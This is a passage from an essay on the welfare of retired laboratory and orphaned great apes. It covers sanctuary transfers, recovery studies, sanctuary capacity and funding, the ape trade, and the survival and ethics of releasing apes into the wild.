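A chimpanzee that is moved may react badly to an anaesthetic or have a heart attack on the truck. The stress continues after it arrives, as it goes through quarantine, gets used to new carers and finds its place among strangers. *Statement on the Council of Councils Working Group Report* (Anderson, 2018), an NIH official's response to the proposed rule, describes both moving and joining a new group as major sources of stress, especially for older chimpanzees. Anderson later said that the danger could last for months.

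Staying at Alamogordo was also dangerous, since the chimpanzees there died at an average rate of about 12% a year between 2019 and 2024. The known loss of one animal in 22 during the transfers equals about four months of deaths at that rate, or nearly nine months if the missing chimpanzee also died because of the move. These numbers are small and leave out later deaths that the stress of moving may have caused. They still suggest that NIH gave too much weight to the risk of the journey compared with the risk of old age in New Mexico.

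If one chimpanzee in 22 dies on the way to the sanctuary and the move has no other effect on how long they live, it shortens each chimpanzee's remaining life by about 4.5% on average. The move is then worth the risk if it makes the rest of her life at least 5% better. That is much easier to achieve for a chimpanzee who might live another ten years and has had only one companion than for one with six months left, who could spend most of that time in quarantine.

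Nobody can measure a chimpanzee's life to within 5%, but the calculation shows the flaw in the working group's original rule, which was based only on whether a move would shorten life and left out any improvement in the life that remained. Many commenters made this objection. One suggestion was to require evidence that a chimpanzee would be better off after the move, rather than evidence that it would probably survive. This would have protected apes that were content where they were, but might also have kept many in laboratories because nobody could prove the benefit in advance.

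The staff's retirement partly justifies NIH's reversal. NIH's veterinarians had listed a change of carers among the stresses that could bring on a fatal heart attack. Once the carers were leaving, the chimpanzees would face that stress whether they moved or not.

Friendships made some choices harder. In early 2022, nine chimpanzees were probably healthy enough to go to Chimp Haven, but each was closely bonded to a sicker one. NIH kept the pairs together and planned to reconsider moving the healthier animal after its companion died. This spared the pair a separation, but the survivor might then lose its friend and its home within a few months. Moving both animals together avoids this if the sicker one can travel. Huey and Pancake, a male and female who had been devoted to each other for more than twenty years, went to Louisiana on the same truck.

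No one could ask the chimpanzees whether they wanted to move from New Mexico to Louisiana. Keepers can sometimes learn what an ape prefers by opening a door and watching what it does, but the chimpanzees could not try living in Louisiana and then return. Most of the Alamogordo chimpanzees went into their crates without an anaesthetic, but this shows at most that they were willing to enter them.

So other people judged for the chimpanzees, and most had some stake in the answer. The laboratories were paid to keep the animals, the carers were attached to them, and the campaigners had spent years promising their supporters a sanctuary. For this reason, several people who commented on NIH's rules wanted independent experts to assess the chimpanzees. NIH used veterinarians who worked for none of the facilities, but they still worked for NIH. The timing of the move depended largely on when the chimpanzees'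 carers wanted to stop working, and neither the veterinarians nor the judge settled it.

### Recovery after laboratory life

Al and Kamaka, two wild-born males in their fifties, had lived as a pair at Alamogordo. As far as Smith knows, they had never lived with females in captivity. At Chimp Haven they joined a group with four females and another male, and she said they were "enamored" from the start. In June 2026, Fanpage.it's *Dopo decenni nei laboratori di ricerca Shogun e Harry Danger ritornano liberi* described the first Alamogordo group to enter one of the sanctuary's forest habitats. Shogun ate first, then explored and took a long nap with a view of the water. Harry Danger, who staff think was born in the wild, went almost straight into the trees.

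These stories come from organisations that depend on donors, so they have good reason to tell the happiest ones. The stories show that some chimpanzees can still enjoy new companions and surroundings in old age, but not how many do.

Kalcher-Sommersguter and colleagues studied recovery more systematically in chimpanzees from a laboratory in Austria. They had spent many years alone in cages before their keepers formed them into groups. Some had been isolated as infants and others somewhat later. In *Early maternal loss affects social integration of chimpanzees throughout their lifetime* (2015), the researchers compared them with two groups of zoo chimpanzees, one of wild-caught animals that had lost their mothers early and one of zoo-born animals that had not.

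At first, the former laboratory chimpanzees spent time close to fewer companions than the zoo chimpanzees did, but this difference had disappeared by their second year in a group. Grooming, which requires more trust and give-and-take, did not recover as well. The laboratory chimpanzees isolated earliest groomed less than the zoo-born animals, but so did the zoo chimpanzees that had lost their mothers early.

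That last comparison suggests that losing a mother does lasting harm even without decades in a laboratory. It cannot prove this, because the researchers could not observe the animals' early lives and the groups differed in other ways. But it fits the evidence on hand-reared zoo chimpanzees, whose abnormal behaviour may also reflect early harm. A good sanctuary seems able to give such apes company again, but not to make up fully for what they would have learned from a mother.

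Ferdowsian and colleagues (2011), in *Signs of Mood and Anxiety Disorders in Chimpanzees*, asked whether the damage resembles human mental illness. They rewrote the psychiatric criteria for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder as observable behaviour, then applied them to chimpanzees in the wild and in sanctuaries. Some of the sanctuary chimpanzees had been used in experiments, and others were orphans of the bushmeat and pet trades. More than half of the sanctuary chimpanzees met the criteria for depression, compared with very few of the wild ones. The difference for post-traumatic stress disorder was also large.

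Rosati and colleagues (2013) replied in *Assessing the psychological health of captive and wild apes* that criteria designed for people who can describe their feelings are a weak tool for animals that cannot talk. They wanted researchers to use behaviour that observers can identify reliably in every population, and to allow for what is normal in the species and how each animal grew up.

The last point matters most for retirement. A comparison with wild animals cannot show whether a chimpanzee meets the criteria because of the laboratory, the loss of its mother or its present life in the sanctuary. Ferdowsian and colleagues provide good evidence that many rescued chimpanzees behave very differently from wild ones, and some reason to suspect lasting distress. Their results cannot show whether the move to a sanctuary helped. To find out, researchers would need to assess the same animals in the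 laboratory and again several years after they left. They could do this with the 33 chimpanzees in Texas if they start before the first animals leave.

### Who pays for the rest of their lives

Retirement can last for decades. The three oldest chimpanzees at Chimp Haven in 2022 were all 61. NIH contributes to the daily care of its former animals but does not pay for construction, so the sanctuary had to raise at least $4 million from private donors to house the group from Alamogordo. It raised more than $5.6 million, according to the Annenberg Foundation's *Chimp Haven Welcomes First of Alamogordo Primate Facility Chimps*. Even so, 16 of the 21 new arrivals were still in quarantine quarters in April 2025 because construction was unfinished. Chimpanzees were moving into new bedrooms and play yards by the end of August 2026, according to the Bossier Press-Tribune (2026).

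A sanctuary can also fail. National Geographic's *What do we owe former lab chimps?* describes the closure of Wildlife Waystation in California. Other facilities took in most of its animals within a year, but 18 chimpanzees remained without a secure home. Most had come from a New York University laboratory that had closed as well.

The risk is clearest in Liberia. From the 1970s until the early 2000s, American researchers used more than 400 chimpanzees there in work on hepatitis B vaccines, and many of them had come from the wild as infants. When the research ended, the survivors lived on islands in mangrove forest. They had space and companions, but the islands did not grow enough food for them, so people had to bring it by boat.

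In 2015, the New York Blood Center, which had run the research, stopped paying for the chimpanzees' care. They could not feed themselves where they were, and they could not leave. According to *Chimpanzees Once Used for Vaccine Research Get Health Checks* (Asadu, 2026), the charity now called Humane World for Animals took permanent responsibility for the 60 that remained. Otherwise, they could have starved on an island that looked much more like freedom than any cage in Alamogordo.

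The charity's Second Chance Chimpanzee Refuge now gives the animals vaccinations, dental care and X-rays. In 2026 their average age was between 30 and 35, so some of them may still need people to send supplies by boat in the 2050s.

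## African sanctuaries for orphaned apes

People still take infant apes from African forests, as they once did for the hepatitis research in Liberia, but now mostly to sell them as pets or to private zoos. Officials confiscate some, and African sanctuaries exist largely to take them in.

### From capture to confiscation

For decades, hunters shot adult apes mainly for meat and sold surviving infants as a sideline. Some bands now hunt for the infants and leave the dead adults behind, according to the trade investigator Daniel Stiles, interviewed in *The chimpanzees paying the price in the global wildlife trade* (Ashly, 2026). An infant chimpanzee can sell for up to $200,000, but the poacher often gets no more than $100. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, poachers also use captured infant bonobos to lure adults within range, according to AP's *A rare sanctuary in Congo looks after baby bonobos*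 (2026).

Hunters usually kill several other apes for each infant they capture. Lincoln Park Zoo's *Primates as Pets* cites a United Nations estimate of five to ten killed for every infant taken. Ashly puts the figure at up to 25 for every orphan that survives, which is higher partly because it includes infants that die on the way.

Some infants stay in the country, where people keep them as pets or raise them for meat. Others go abroad. In December 2024, Turkish customs officers found a five-month-old gorilla in a crate labelled as containing rabbits. In May 2026, officers at Cairo airport stopped a passenger who was taking three infant chimpanzees to India. This was one of four international seizures of great apes by August, according to PEGAS's *Major live wildlife seizures made in Egypt, Nigeria and India in 2026* (2026). PEGAS, a campaign against the ape trade, adds that experts think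 up to ten shipments get through for each one seized. Some shipments have permits that falsely describe wild infants as captive-bred, so an officer who checks the papers may find nothing wrong.

### Manno's move to Sweetwaters

Traffickers took a chimpanzee named Manno from his mother in Central Africa soon after he was born. He spent three years at a zoo in Iraqi Kurdistan, alone in a small cage on top of a crate of boa constrictors. Staff dressed him in children's clothes, and visitors gave him sweets and cigarettes, and he learned to smoke. He reached Sweetwaters Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Kenya in 2016, after a transfer that took a year to plan.

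A sanctuary normally begins by putting a new arrival in quarantine, where staff examine and treat it. Nearly all orphans arrive severely malnourished or dehydrated. They also need people to care for them, because a young ape depends on its mother for years. Manno was terrified of other chimpanzees, and Stephen Mukundi, the head caregiver, stayed with him each day until Manno fell asleep. At Lola ya Bonobo, a sanctuary near Kinshasa, each infant has a human foster mother who bottle-feeds it and looks after it for years.

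After quarantine, an infant usually joins a peer group of other recent arrivals. Six months to two years later, it moves into a group of 10 to 30 apes of both sexes and all ages, as Wobber and Hare (2011) describe in *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries*. At Sweetwaters, staff introduce a newcomer to a calm female first and to the dominant males last, because a hostile male can make the introduction fail. Manno now lives in one of the two adult groups and is competing to lead it.

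In the sanctuaries that Wobber and Hare describe, these groups spend the day in forest enclosures of 5 to 40 hectares. The apes eat wild plants and food that staff bring, and can split into smaller parties as wild apes do. At night they return to dormitories. They therefore have more choice of food, movement and company than most zoo apes, but people still decide whether they breed or leave. Sweetwaters gives its females contraception. Every evening, Mukundi decides which chimpanzees sleep together, because some pairs of males might kill each other.

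Some apes escape. Alley, a female chimpanzee at Sweetwaters, learned that dry wood does not conduct electricity and used sticks to hold the fence's live wires apart. Other chimpanzees collected sticks and handed them to her. Staff now keep her in a reinforced enclosure during the day, away from her group, with one elderly male.

In December 2025, a storm broke a fence at Chimfunshi in Zambia, and Jack, the leading male of a group of 15, disappeared. He survived alone for more than four months before neighbours saw him in a tree and staff brought him back, thin but in surprisingly good condition, according to trendkraft's *Vier Monate verschollen*. By then another male had taken his place. Jack could evidently feed himself, at least in a rainy season with plenty of food. It is harder to tell whether he preferred life outside, since he may have been unable to find his way home.

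### The Pan African Sanctuary Alliance

Directors of chimpanzee sanctuaries founded the Pan African Sanctuary Alliance (PASA) in 2000 to share advice and support. PASA now has more than 20 accredited sanctuaries in 13 countries. Limbe Wildlife Centre's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 23 member organisations. In May 2020, PASA's members were looking after 915 chimpanzees, according to Mongabay's *For the western chimpanzee, sanctuaries are more than just a last resort* (2020). The State of the Apes count for the same year was 1,406 great apes in 27 African sanctuaries.

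The members vary in size. Tchimpounga, in the Republic of Congo, has about 150 chimpanzees and Tacugama, in Sierra Leone, about 118, according to *Distribution and prevalence of Sarcina troglodytae in chimpanzees and the environment*. In Cameroon, Ape Action Africa's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2024) lists 120 chimpanzees and 26 gorillas. Sweetwaters has about 35 chimpanzees.

In 2020, PASA members rescued 239 primates, 22% more than the year before, but this figure includes monkeys. Apes have kept arriving since then. In 2025, Tchimpounga took in an infant gorilla that rescuers had found in Mozambique, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *Tchimpounga Sanctuary*. In May 2026, Lola ya Bonobo had 11 young bonobos in its nursery, the newest of which had arrived that year.

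### How well orphans recover

Wobber and Hare expected the orphans to do better than the history of laboratory apes suggests. Most orphans reach a sanctuary at two or three years old. A newborn would be unlikely to survive long with poachers, so they have probably had at least a year with their mothers, and often two or three. In laboratories, infants that lost their mothers after the age of two and then lived with peers later behaved much like mother-reared ones.

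Their first experiment compared 25 orphaned chimpanzees at Tchimpounga with 14 mother-reared chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. In nine sessions before the evening meal, observers noted every ten minutes what each visible animal was doing. Half the zoo chimpanzees rocked at least once, but only one orphan did. Twelve of the 14 zoo chimpanzees ate faeces, compared with one orphan.

This comparison probably makes the sanctuary look better than it should. The adults at Leipzig had grown up in a laboratory, which may explain their rocking better than zoo life does. They were also visible at every check, while some orphans were visible at as few as six of the 46 checks. The difference in faeces-eating is weak evidence about welfare in any case. But even if the orphans' figures are somewhat too low, early loss does not seem to have made rocking common among them.

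In the second experiment, Wobber and Hare measured cortisol in saliva from six orphans and six mother-reared apes at the sanctuaries. The averages were similar, with the orphans' slightly lower, but with only six animals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The third experiment tested 14 orphans and 14 mother-reared infants from the sanctuaries and the zoo on 14 mental tasks. Nine tasks were social, such as following a person's gaze, and five were physical, such as finding hidden food or using a tool. The two groups did equally well on the social tasks, but the orphans did worse on the physical tasks overall, a statistically significant difference.

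Wobber and Hare emphasise that the groups differed significantly on only one of the 14 tasks, which involved judging whether a tool would work. One result among 14 could easily be chance. The orphans' lower combined score is harder to dismiss. Only one of 12 orphans succeeded at using a tool, compared with four of nine mother-reared infants. Young chimpanzees seem to learn tool use largely from their mothers, and a human foster mother and other orphans may not easily replace this.

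Later work on bonobos had similar results. *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos* found that orphans at Lola ya Bonobo socialised and comforted others less than mother-reared bonobos did, but still within the mother-reared range.

Some orphans do much worse. Poco, now in his forties at Sweetwaters, spent years in a cage that a shopkeeper in Burundi hung from the ceiling to attract customers. He couldn't lie down or walk on all fours, and he still walks upright. *Stereotypical Behaviors in Chimpanzees Rescued from the African Bushmeat and Pet Trade* describes abnormal behaviour that persisted in Poco and another male, Safari, long after they joined a group. Poco was probably about three when hunters took him, so his years alone may have harmed him more than the loss of his mother.

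These cases also help explain why Wobber and Hare reached a much more positive conclusion than Ferdowsian and colleagues, whose sample included former laboratory animals. An orphan that soon gets company may well recover most of its normal behaviour, while one that spends years alone may not. The two teams also measured different things.

### Weight, blood and the heart

*Minimal Evidence of Inflammaging in Naturalistic Chimpanzee Populations* cites three studies, including Cole and colleagues (2020), which show that chimpanzees in African sanctuaries weigh less and have lower cholesterol and blood pressure than those in laboratories and zoos. These differences grow with age, although the paper cites one study as an exception. Levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, average between 0.53 and 2.32 milligrams per litre in sanctuaries, compared with 4.4 to 9.7 in laboratories.

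*Age-related physiological dysregulation progresses slowly in semi-free-ranging chimpanzees* combined several such markers into a single measure of ageing. It compared 46 adults at Ngamba Island in Uganda with laboratory chimpanzees and found that the island chimpanzees aged more slowly. All 46 were healthy, which could exaggerate the difference if the laboratory records included sick animals.

The lower cholesterol may matter less than it would in humans. *Comparative Analysis of Serum Lipid Profiles in Sanctuary-Housed Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus)* notes that research has not linked high blood fats to clogged arteries in chimpanzees, and captive chimpanzees' hearts usually fail because of scarring. Sanctuary chimpanzees also do not clearly live longer than zoo chimpanzees. In *Predicting Capacity Demand on Sanctuaries for African Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Faust, Cress and colleagues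 (2011) found no significant difference in survival to age 20 between sanctuary chimpanzees and those in American zoos. But most heart disease develops later, so an advantage could still appear as these chimpanzees age.

Sanctuary chimpanzees differ from laboratory ones in space, diet and company, so these studies cannot separate the effects of each. Diet and exercise are the most likely reasons for the lower weight. Company probably matters more for behaviour, since laboratory infants raised with peers developed far more normally than isolated ones, and even adults that had always lived alone could improve in a group. The effect of forest itself is the least certain. Tacugama and Tchimpounga each have forested and unforested enclosures, so researchers could compare groups with the same staff and similar food, provided that staff had not sent the healthiest animals to the forest.

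### Room for more arrivals

Faust and colleagues studied 11 PASA sanctuaries that held 760 chimpanzees in 2007. An average of 56 more arrived each year, and the population had been growing by 15% a year. Half of the chimpanzees were nine or younger.

If nobody breeds or releases the animals, the population eventually settles where deaths balance arrivals. Its size is then the number of arrivals a year multiplied by the average number of years each animal lives after arriving. In the Japanese records, captive chimpanzees that reached their first birthday died at 34.6 on average, so an orphan that arrives at two or three might live about another 32 years. With 56 arrivals a year, that gives 56 × 32, or about 1,800 chimpanzees, well over twice the number in 2007.

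| Average further life | 28 arrivals a year | 56 arrivals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 560 | 1,120 |
| 32 years | 896 | 1,792 |
| 40 years | 1,120 | 2,240 |

Better care makes the problem worse, because chimpanzees that live longer need their places for longer. If chimpanzees live an average of 32 years after arriving, the sanctuaries could accept only about 24 a year while keeping their population at 760.

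The sanctuaries use contraception because each birth would take a place that an orphan might need. Wild apes have one infant every four to six years. By the same arithmetic, if 100 females each gave birth every five years and the young survived, the sanctuaries would gain 20 chimpanzees a year and eventually need 640 more places.

The population would take decades to reach its final size. Faust and colleagues used a more detailed model and projected between 550 and 1,800 chimpanzees after 20 years, depending on how many arrived and how many the sanctuaries released into the wild. Releases could ease the pressure on sanctuaries, but by 2011 PASA sanctuaries in Congo and Guinea had released only just over 50 chimpanzees. Releasing apes can also double the budget a sanctuary needs, according to *Zoo researchers provide African sanctuaries road map* (2011).

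Growth of 15% a year did not last across the continent. Between 2011 and 2020, the number of apes in African sanctuaries rose by less than 2% a year, according to State of the Apes. Hunters may have been taking fewer infants, which would be good news, but officials may also have confiscated fewer because sanctuaries were full.

Taking in more chimpanzees also adds costs beyond food. Members of a group start to fight when it grows too large, especially as infants become adolescents, so a sanctuary that keeps accepting chimpanzees eventually needs another enclosure and dormitory.

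### Sanctuaries or forests

Critics argue that this money would save more apes if it were spent in the wild, and the figures largely support this. Ashly puts the wild chimpanzee population at as few as 170,000, so the 1,261 in African sanctuaries are less than 1% of it. The United Nations estimate in *Primates as Pets* implies that about 2,000 wild chimpanzees a year were lost to the illegal trade between 2005 and 2011, compared with the 56 a year that the 11 sanctuaries took in.

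Preventing a capture also saves more lives than rescuing the infant afterwards. If hunters kill five to ten apes for each infant they capture, stopping them saves six to eleven, including the infant. Patrols would then save more apes than sanctuaries for the same money, as long as preventing one capture cost less than six times as much as caring for one orphan for 32 years. Patrols might save fewer apes if the hunters moved to another forest.

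Defenders reply that patrols and laws against the trade also depend on sanctuaries. When an officer finds an infant chimpanzee in a market, its mother is dead and it is too young to survive alone. Without a sanctuary, the officer can leave it with the seller, kill it or find a zoo that will take it. Mongabay's article on western chimpanzees credits sanctuaries with helping to tighten laws and curb the trade, and *Fighting Wildlife Crime* says PASA's member sanctuaries help bring traffickers to justice.

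However, confiscation alone is unlikely to deter large traffickers. If ten shipments succeed for each one seized, they lose about one in eleven, which they can easily afford when an infant sells for $200,000. Confiscation may do more to deter a villager who keeps a single chimpanzee or hopes to sell one locally. The law enforcement argument therefore best supports having enough sanctuary places for the apes that officials seize, and it depends on courts also punishing the sellers.

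The other defence rests on what people owe the individual ape, whether or not rescuing it helps save the species. An orphan in a crate can suffer and may have fifty years ahead of it, and people have killed its family. Someone who found it could not justify leaving it to die by pointing out that the same money would protect more chimpanzees elsewhere. Critics can answer that the chimpanzees that patrols would save are individuals too, even though nobody can identify them. This answer is strong when a charity is deciding whether to build another enclosure, but weaker once a sanctuary has accepted an ape, because the ape then depends on the sanctuary and has nowhere else to go.

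The money may also not be available for patrols, because some people who give to help a particular orphan might give nothing for a patrol. PASA's *Rescue Orphaned Primates* raises funds with reports on individual animals, such as one from February 2026 about the recovery of an orphan named Siaka. Many sanctuaries now also run conservation and community projects, so they don't spend everything on the apes they hold.

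Governments could settle part of the dispute by paying for the care of the apes they confiscate. *Status of captive apes* identified 56 sanctuaries in countries where apes live wild, and governments owned only eight of them. At most of the others, a charity may have to pay for thirty years of care for an infant that officials confiscated.

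## Releasing captive-raised apes into the wild

A sanctuary can stop paying for an ape's food and housing if the ape learns to live in a forest without help, but few apes get the chance. Humle, Colin and colleagues (2010), in *Group Release of Sanctuary Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, warn that releases cannot solve overcrowding in sanctuaries, since only some chimpanzees are fit for release and few forests are suitable. An ape that survives release makes nearly all the decisions that keepers used to make for it.

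### What an ape has to learn

A wild ape learns how to live from its mother and companions over many years. *Best Practice Guidelines for the Re-introduction of Great Apes* (Beck, Walkup and colleagues, 2007) lists what a captive ape must know before it can live without a keeper. It has to recognise food and get at it, sometimes with tools. It must build nests to sleep in, climb and travel through trees, avoid predators and stay safe near water. It also has to behave acceptably towards other apes of every age and both sexes, or they may drive it off or kill it.

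A released ape must also keep away from people. In *Animal Crisis*, Crary and Gruen (2022) describe people shooting orangutans that enter palm oil plantations and attacking those that look for food in villages.

At the Chimpanzee Conservation Center in Guinea, which Humle and colleagues studied, chimpanzees under nine spend about six hours a day in the bush with staff. There they practise climbing, nest-building and finding water, and learn which plants to eat and which to avoid. The 12 chimpanzees the centre chose for its first release had trained there for seven to 11 years. They knew at least 49 kinds of food plant and edible termites.

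Apes learn quickly by watching. They can pick up how to feed on termites this way, but also how to break into food stores or use boats. An orphan that bonds with its human foster mother may go on seeking people out. Beck and colleagues therefore advise carers to withdraw gradually while the young ape is between 18 months and six years old, as it spends more time with other apes.

Early experience seems to have a lasting effect on how well apes cope with release. Chimpanzees and orangutans that lived in the wild with their mothers for at least a year are better candidates, even after many years in poor captive conditions. Apes are less likely to survive if they were taken by hunters before their first birthday, reared intensively by hand, or kept in captivity past puberty. Beck and colleagues allow for exceptions and say the pattern has not been adequately tested in gorillas and bonobos. They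 see little scientific justification for releasing apes born in captivity, except when a sanctuary in the species' home country releases infants along with their group.

### From quarantine to monitoring

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, published these guidelines. The recommendations that Beck and colleagues edited are advice rather than law, although governments and zoo associations have adopted the IUCN's core reintroduction guidelines into their own policies. Their first principle is that protecting wild apes takes priority over the welfare of captive ones. The main stages are as follows:

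1. Planning: managers write a proposal with measurable goals, and outside experts review it. They also consider whether the money would do more good if they spent it on protecting wild apes.
2. Site: the forest should lie within the species' historic range, have enough food in every season and be far from people. Whatever made apes disappear there, such as hunting, must have stopped or declined enough to no longer threaten them.
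3. Choice of animals: at least two independent experts assess each ape's behaviour, and genetic tests check that it belongs to the right subspecies.
4. Health: each ape spends at least 90 days in quarantine, where veterinarians examine it, test it for disease and vaccinate it if necessary.
5. Release: apes usually wait in an enclosure at the site until they are used to it. Staff may go on feeding and protecting them after opening the door, an approach known as soft release.
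6. Monitoring: staff follow all the apes, or a representative sample, for at least a year. They need a plan for treating injured animals and recapturing those that cannot cope.

Before release, veterinarians screen apes for infections that wild apes in the area don't already have or that would do serious harm if they spread. They don't try to remove every parasite, because an ape that arrives without any may fall seriously ill when it is first exposed to those in the forest.

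Even a careful project can depart from its plan. In Guinea, a bush fire destroyed the enclosure at the release site in January 2008 and left only a 25-square-metre cage. Some of the chimpanzees had also learned to escape from the sanctuary by laying branches across the fence wires. Staff moved four adult males to the cage in March and a fifth in June. The other seven chimpanzees, including all the females, arrived on the day of the release and had no time to get used to the site.

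### How many survived

The programmes' records vary widely in quality. The table's figures for Conkouati-Douli National Park come from *Survival, interactions with conspecifics and reproduction in 37 chimpanzees* (Goossens, Setchell and colleagues, 2005), and those for Guinea come from Humle and colleagues. The orangutan figures come from Alexandra Palmer's *Kill, incarcerate, or liberate?* (2018), an anthropological study of orangutan rescue. The gorillas were part of a programme that the Aspinall Foundation, a British conservation charity, has monitored closely.

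| Release | Number | What happened afterwards | Births recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, Conkouati-Douli, Congo, 1996–2001 | 37 | After eight years of monitoring, 23 present, 5 dead, 9 missing | 5 |
| Chimpanzees, Haut Niger, Guinea, 2008 | 12 | After nearly two years, 9 living free | 2 |
| Gorillas, Gabon and Congo, 1996–2006 | 51 | Annual survival of 97.4% | 11 |
| Orangutans, Meratus, Borneo, 1997–2002 | 345 | In 2009, observers saw 16 to 18 | No count |

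Between 23 and 32 of the 37 chimpanzees at Conkouati survived (62% to 86%), depending on how many of the nine missing animals died. Neither extreme is likely. Several females appeared to join wild groups for long periods, so a missing female may have done the same. A missing male is more likely to have died, because wild chimpanzees often attacked the released males.

These chimpanzees had been free for between three and eight years. If the average was five and a half, the range in their overall survival corresponds to annual survival of roughly 92% to 97%. The gorillas' annual rate of 97.4% is close to the upper end, and at that rate about 77% would be alive ten years after release. Nine females had 11 infants, nine of which survived their first year. Each adult female gave birth about once every five years on average, which is not significantly different from the rate in wild populations.

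The gorillas had an important advantage because they had no established groups to fight. According to Mongabay's *Orphaned gorillas successfully reintroduced where apes had been hunted to extinction* (2013), most of them were orphans of the bushmeat trade, and they went to places where hunters had already wiped out the local apes.

In Guinea, two males and three females had formed a group at the release site by September 2010, and two of these females had healthy infants. Another female had moved into a wild community. The released chimpanzees used habitat types much as wild ones in the park did. This is a good result, but with only 12 animals, one more death would have lowered the proportion living free from 75% to 67%.

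The outcomes of orangutan releases are much less well documented, partly because few of the earlier projects followed the animals afterwards. Palmer estimates that projects have released more than 2,100 orangutans since the 1960s. The projects that reported results claimed success rates between 20% and 80%, but some counted orangutans that trackers had lost as successes. At Sungai Wain in Borneo, four years of tracking suggested that between 20% and 45% survived. At Meratus, observers found only about 5% of the orangutans released, but many more may have been alive and unseen. A survival range calculated like the one for Conkouati would run from 5% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to judge the programme by.

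According to a report from Barcelona Zoo (2024), well-documented releases of chimpanzees and gorillas appear to have high survival rates. These rates may make release look safer than it usually is, because a team that can track its apes every day can also treat their injuries, and a team that loses most of its apes has less reason to publish.

Donors are part of the problem. One of Palmer's interviewees said that an ape running from an open cage makes a good fundraising story, but following the ape until it dies doesn't. Staff can also persuade themselves that apes they no longer see are doing well. Monitoring has improved since the early releases, and one large Indonesian organisation now follows released orangutans intensively for three months and less closely for up to two years.

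In 2025, news outlets reported a promising release of eastern lowland gorillas in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Re:wild's *Four female gorillas reintroduced to the wild* reports that four rescued females joined an isolated population of eight on Mount Tshiaberimu in Virunga National Park. The females followed the silverback, the group's adult male, and copied him. In IFLScience's *Four gorillas rescued from illegal wildlife trade have been rewilded*, the head of gorilla monitoring says that within three days they were eating bamboo and other mountain plants they had never eaten before, and that they later ate more kinds of plant than any of the resident gorillas.

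The Nightly's *Gorillas once caught by wildlife traffickers set free in historic reintroduction* reports that in earlier releases of eastern gorillas, some animals died or disappeared within weeks, and others were too young to survive without a mother's milk. The females released at Tshiaberimu were adults and had a resident male to learn from. But they had been on contraception in the sanctuary, so it will take longer to find out whether they can raise young.

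### How releases fail

Wild apes can be the greatest danger to released apes. At Conkouati, encounters with wild chimpanzees were a major cause of death among released males, and Goossens and colleagues estimate that 40% to 50% of the males would have died without veterinary treatment. They advise against releasing males where wild chimpanzees live, and consider adolescent females the best candidates because wild communities may accept them. But the centre in Guinea released six males near wild chimpanzees. Humle and colleagues attribute the centre's success to long preparation and to the park's mixture of forest and savanna, so the result may not apply in dense forest.

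An earlier project in Senegal moved its chimpanzees to islands in the Gambia after wild chimpanzees attacked them. The islands kept them safe from these attacks, but keepers continued to look after them throughout. The population grew from 50 to 69 in 25 years, according to Conservation Evidence. Infant mortality was 18%, lower than in the wild.

Disease can harm both the released apes and any wild ones they meet. Samboja Lestari, a rescue centre in Borneo, had 44 orangutans with tuberculosis when Palmer visited in 2016. Freeing an infected orangutan might improve its life for a while, but it could infect other orangutans, which would gain nothing from its release.

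Some released apes return to people. They may raid crops or, because they have no fear of humans, attack villagers. If an ape is aggressive towards people more than once, Beck and colleagues recommend that staff move it to a very remote area or return it to captivity. If no captive place is available, they recommend killing it. People living near a release site bear some of the risk, and Beck and colleagues want managers to obtain their support before any ape arrives.

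Other apes remain dependent on food from people. Some projects put fruit on platforms in the forest at set times, which can keep a poor forager alive. But Palmer found that at sites where tourists come to watch, generations of orangutans may remain attracted to people and rely on the food. Tourists can also pass on infections, and researchers have raised concerns about high infant mortality. Bukit Lawang in Sumatra stopped using its platforms in 2015. Feeding without tourists avoids some of these problems, but it is unclear whether it saves more lives than feeding only the apes that need it.

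### Captivity, a risky release or killing

Some apes clearly cannot live in the wild. Crary and Gruen describe Hope, a Sumatran orangutan whose injuries left her blind. She will spend the rest of her life in a sanctuary. It is harder to decide whether to release an orangutan that can see and climb but finds little food or keeps approaching people.

Palmer interviewed 81 people in depth, most of them involved in orangutan conservation or welfare. Many accepted that protecting forest does more for the species than rescue and release. Rescue and release cost about $44,000 per orangutan over its lifetime, roughly 12 times as much as protecting one by conserving its habitat. They continued to rescue and release orphans largely because they found the alternatives, killing them or keeping them in captivity for life, impractical or wrong.

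Most were willing to kill an orangutan that was obviously suffering, although several said that the Indonesian government rarely gives permission. Very few would consider killing a healthy one. Some argued that humans had destroyed these animals' homes and so owed them help. Others feared that villagers would see no reason to spare orangutans if conservationists killed them too. One man favoured killing the orphans to save money, but when Sara Fell Hicks, a veterinary volunteer, asked whether he would do it himself, he said no.

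His refusal shows how hard killing is, but not that it is always wrong. Four of the people Palmer interviewed thought that some centres might have to consider killing orangutans they could not release. One reason was to free money for the others, and another was that death might be better than decades in a crowded cage. The second reason is stronger because it concerns the orangutan's own interests, but it applies only if there is no decent place to keep the animal.

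Many cages in orangutan centres are smaller than the size recommended for apes in laboratories, and the centres held about 1,250 orangutans when Palmer wrote. The researcher Graham Banes suggested moving orangutans that could never be released to refurbished zoos in developing countries. Others worried that this would give zoos a legal way to obtain animals from the wild. Benjamin Beck, who edited the IUCN guidelines, told Palmer that a good life in captivity was acceptable and that release was not morally essential. Leif Cocks, a former zookeeper who now runs an orangutan charity, considers even a good zoo a prison for orangutans.

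The remaining option is to release an orangutan that will probably die. Defenders of this option speak of "death with dignity". The primatologist Carel van Schaik said that orangutans should have a fighting chance unless they were likely to disturb people. Sri Suci Utami Atmoko, an Indonesian researcher, suggested that Western supporters often gave more weight to welfare, while Indonesians were more willing to let an animal try to live in the forest, even if it might die there. Palmer's interviews don't show how common either view is, and Cocks and van Schaik don't fit the pattern neatly.

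An ape is unlikely to find starving in a forest more dignified than dying in a clinic. Dignity may matter even if the ape has no concept of it. Some supporters of release also have aims that don't concern the individual ape. Paulinus Kristianto, who manages a rescue centre in Borneo, said that his goal was to restore the natural order rather than to give each orangutan a good life. That is a reasonable goal, but a weak reason to impose a high risk of death on an animal that could live well elsewhere.

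### How much risk a keeper may impose

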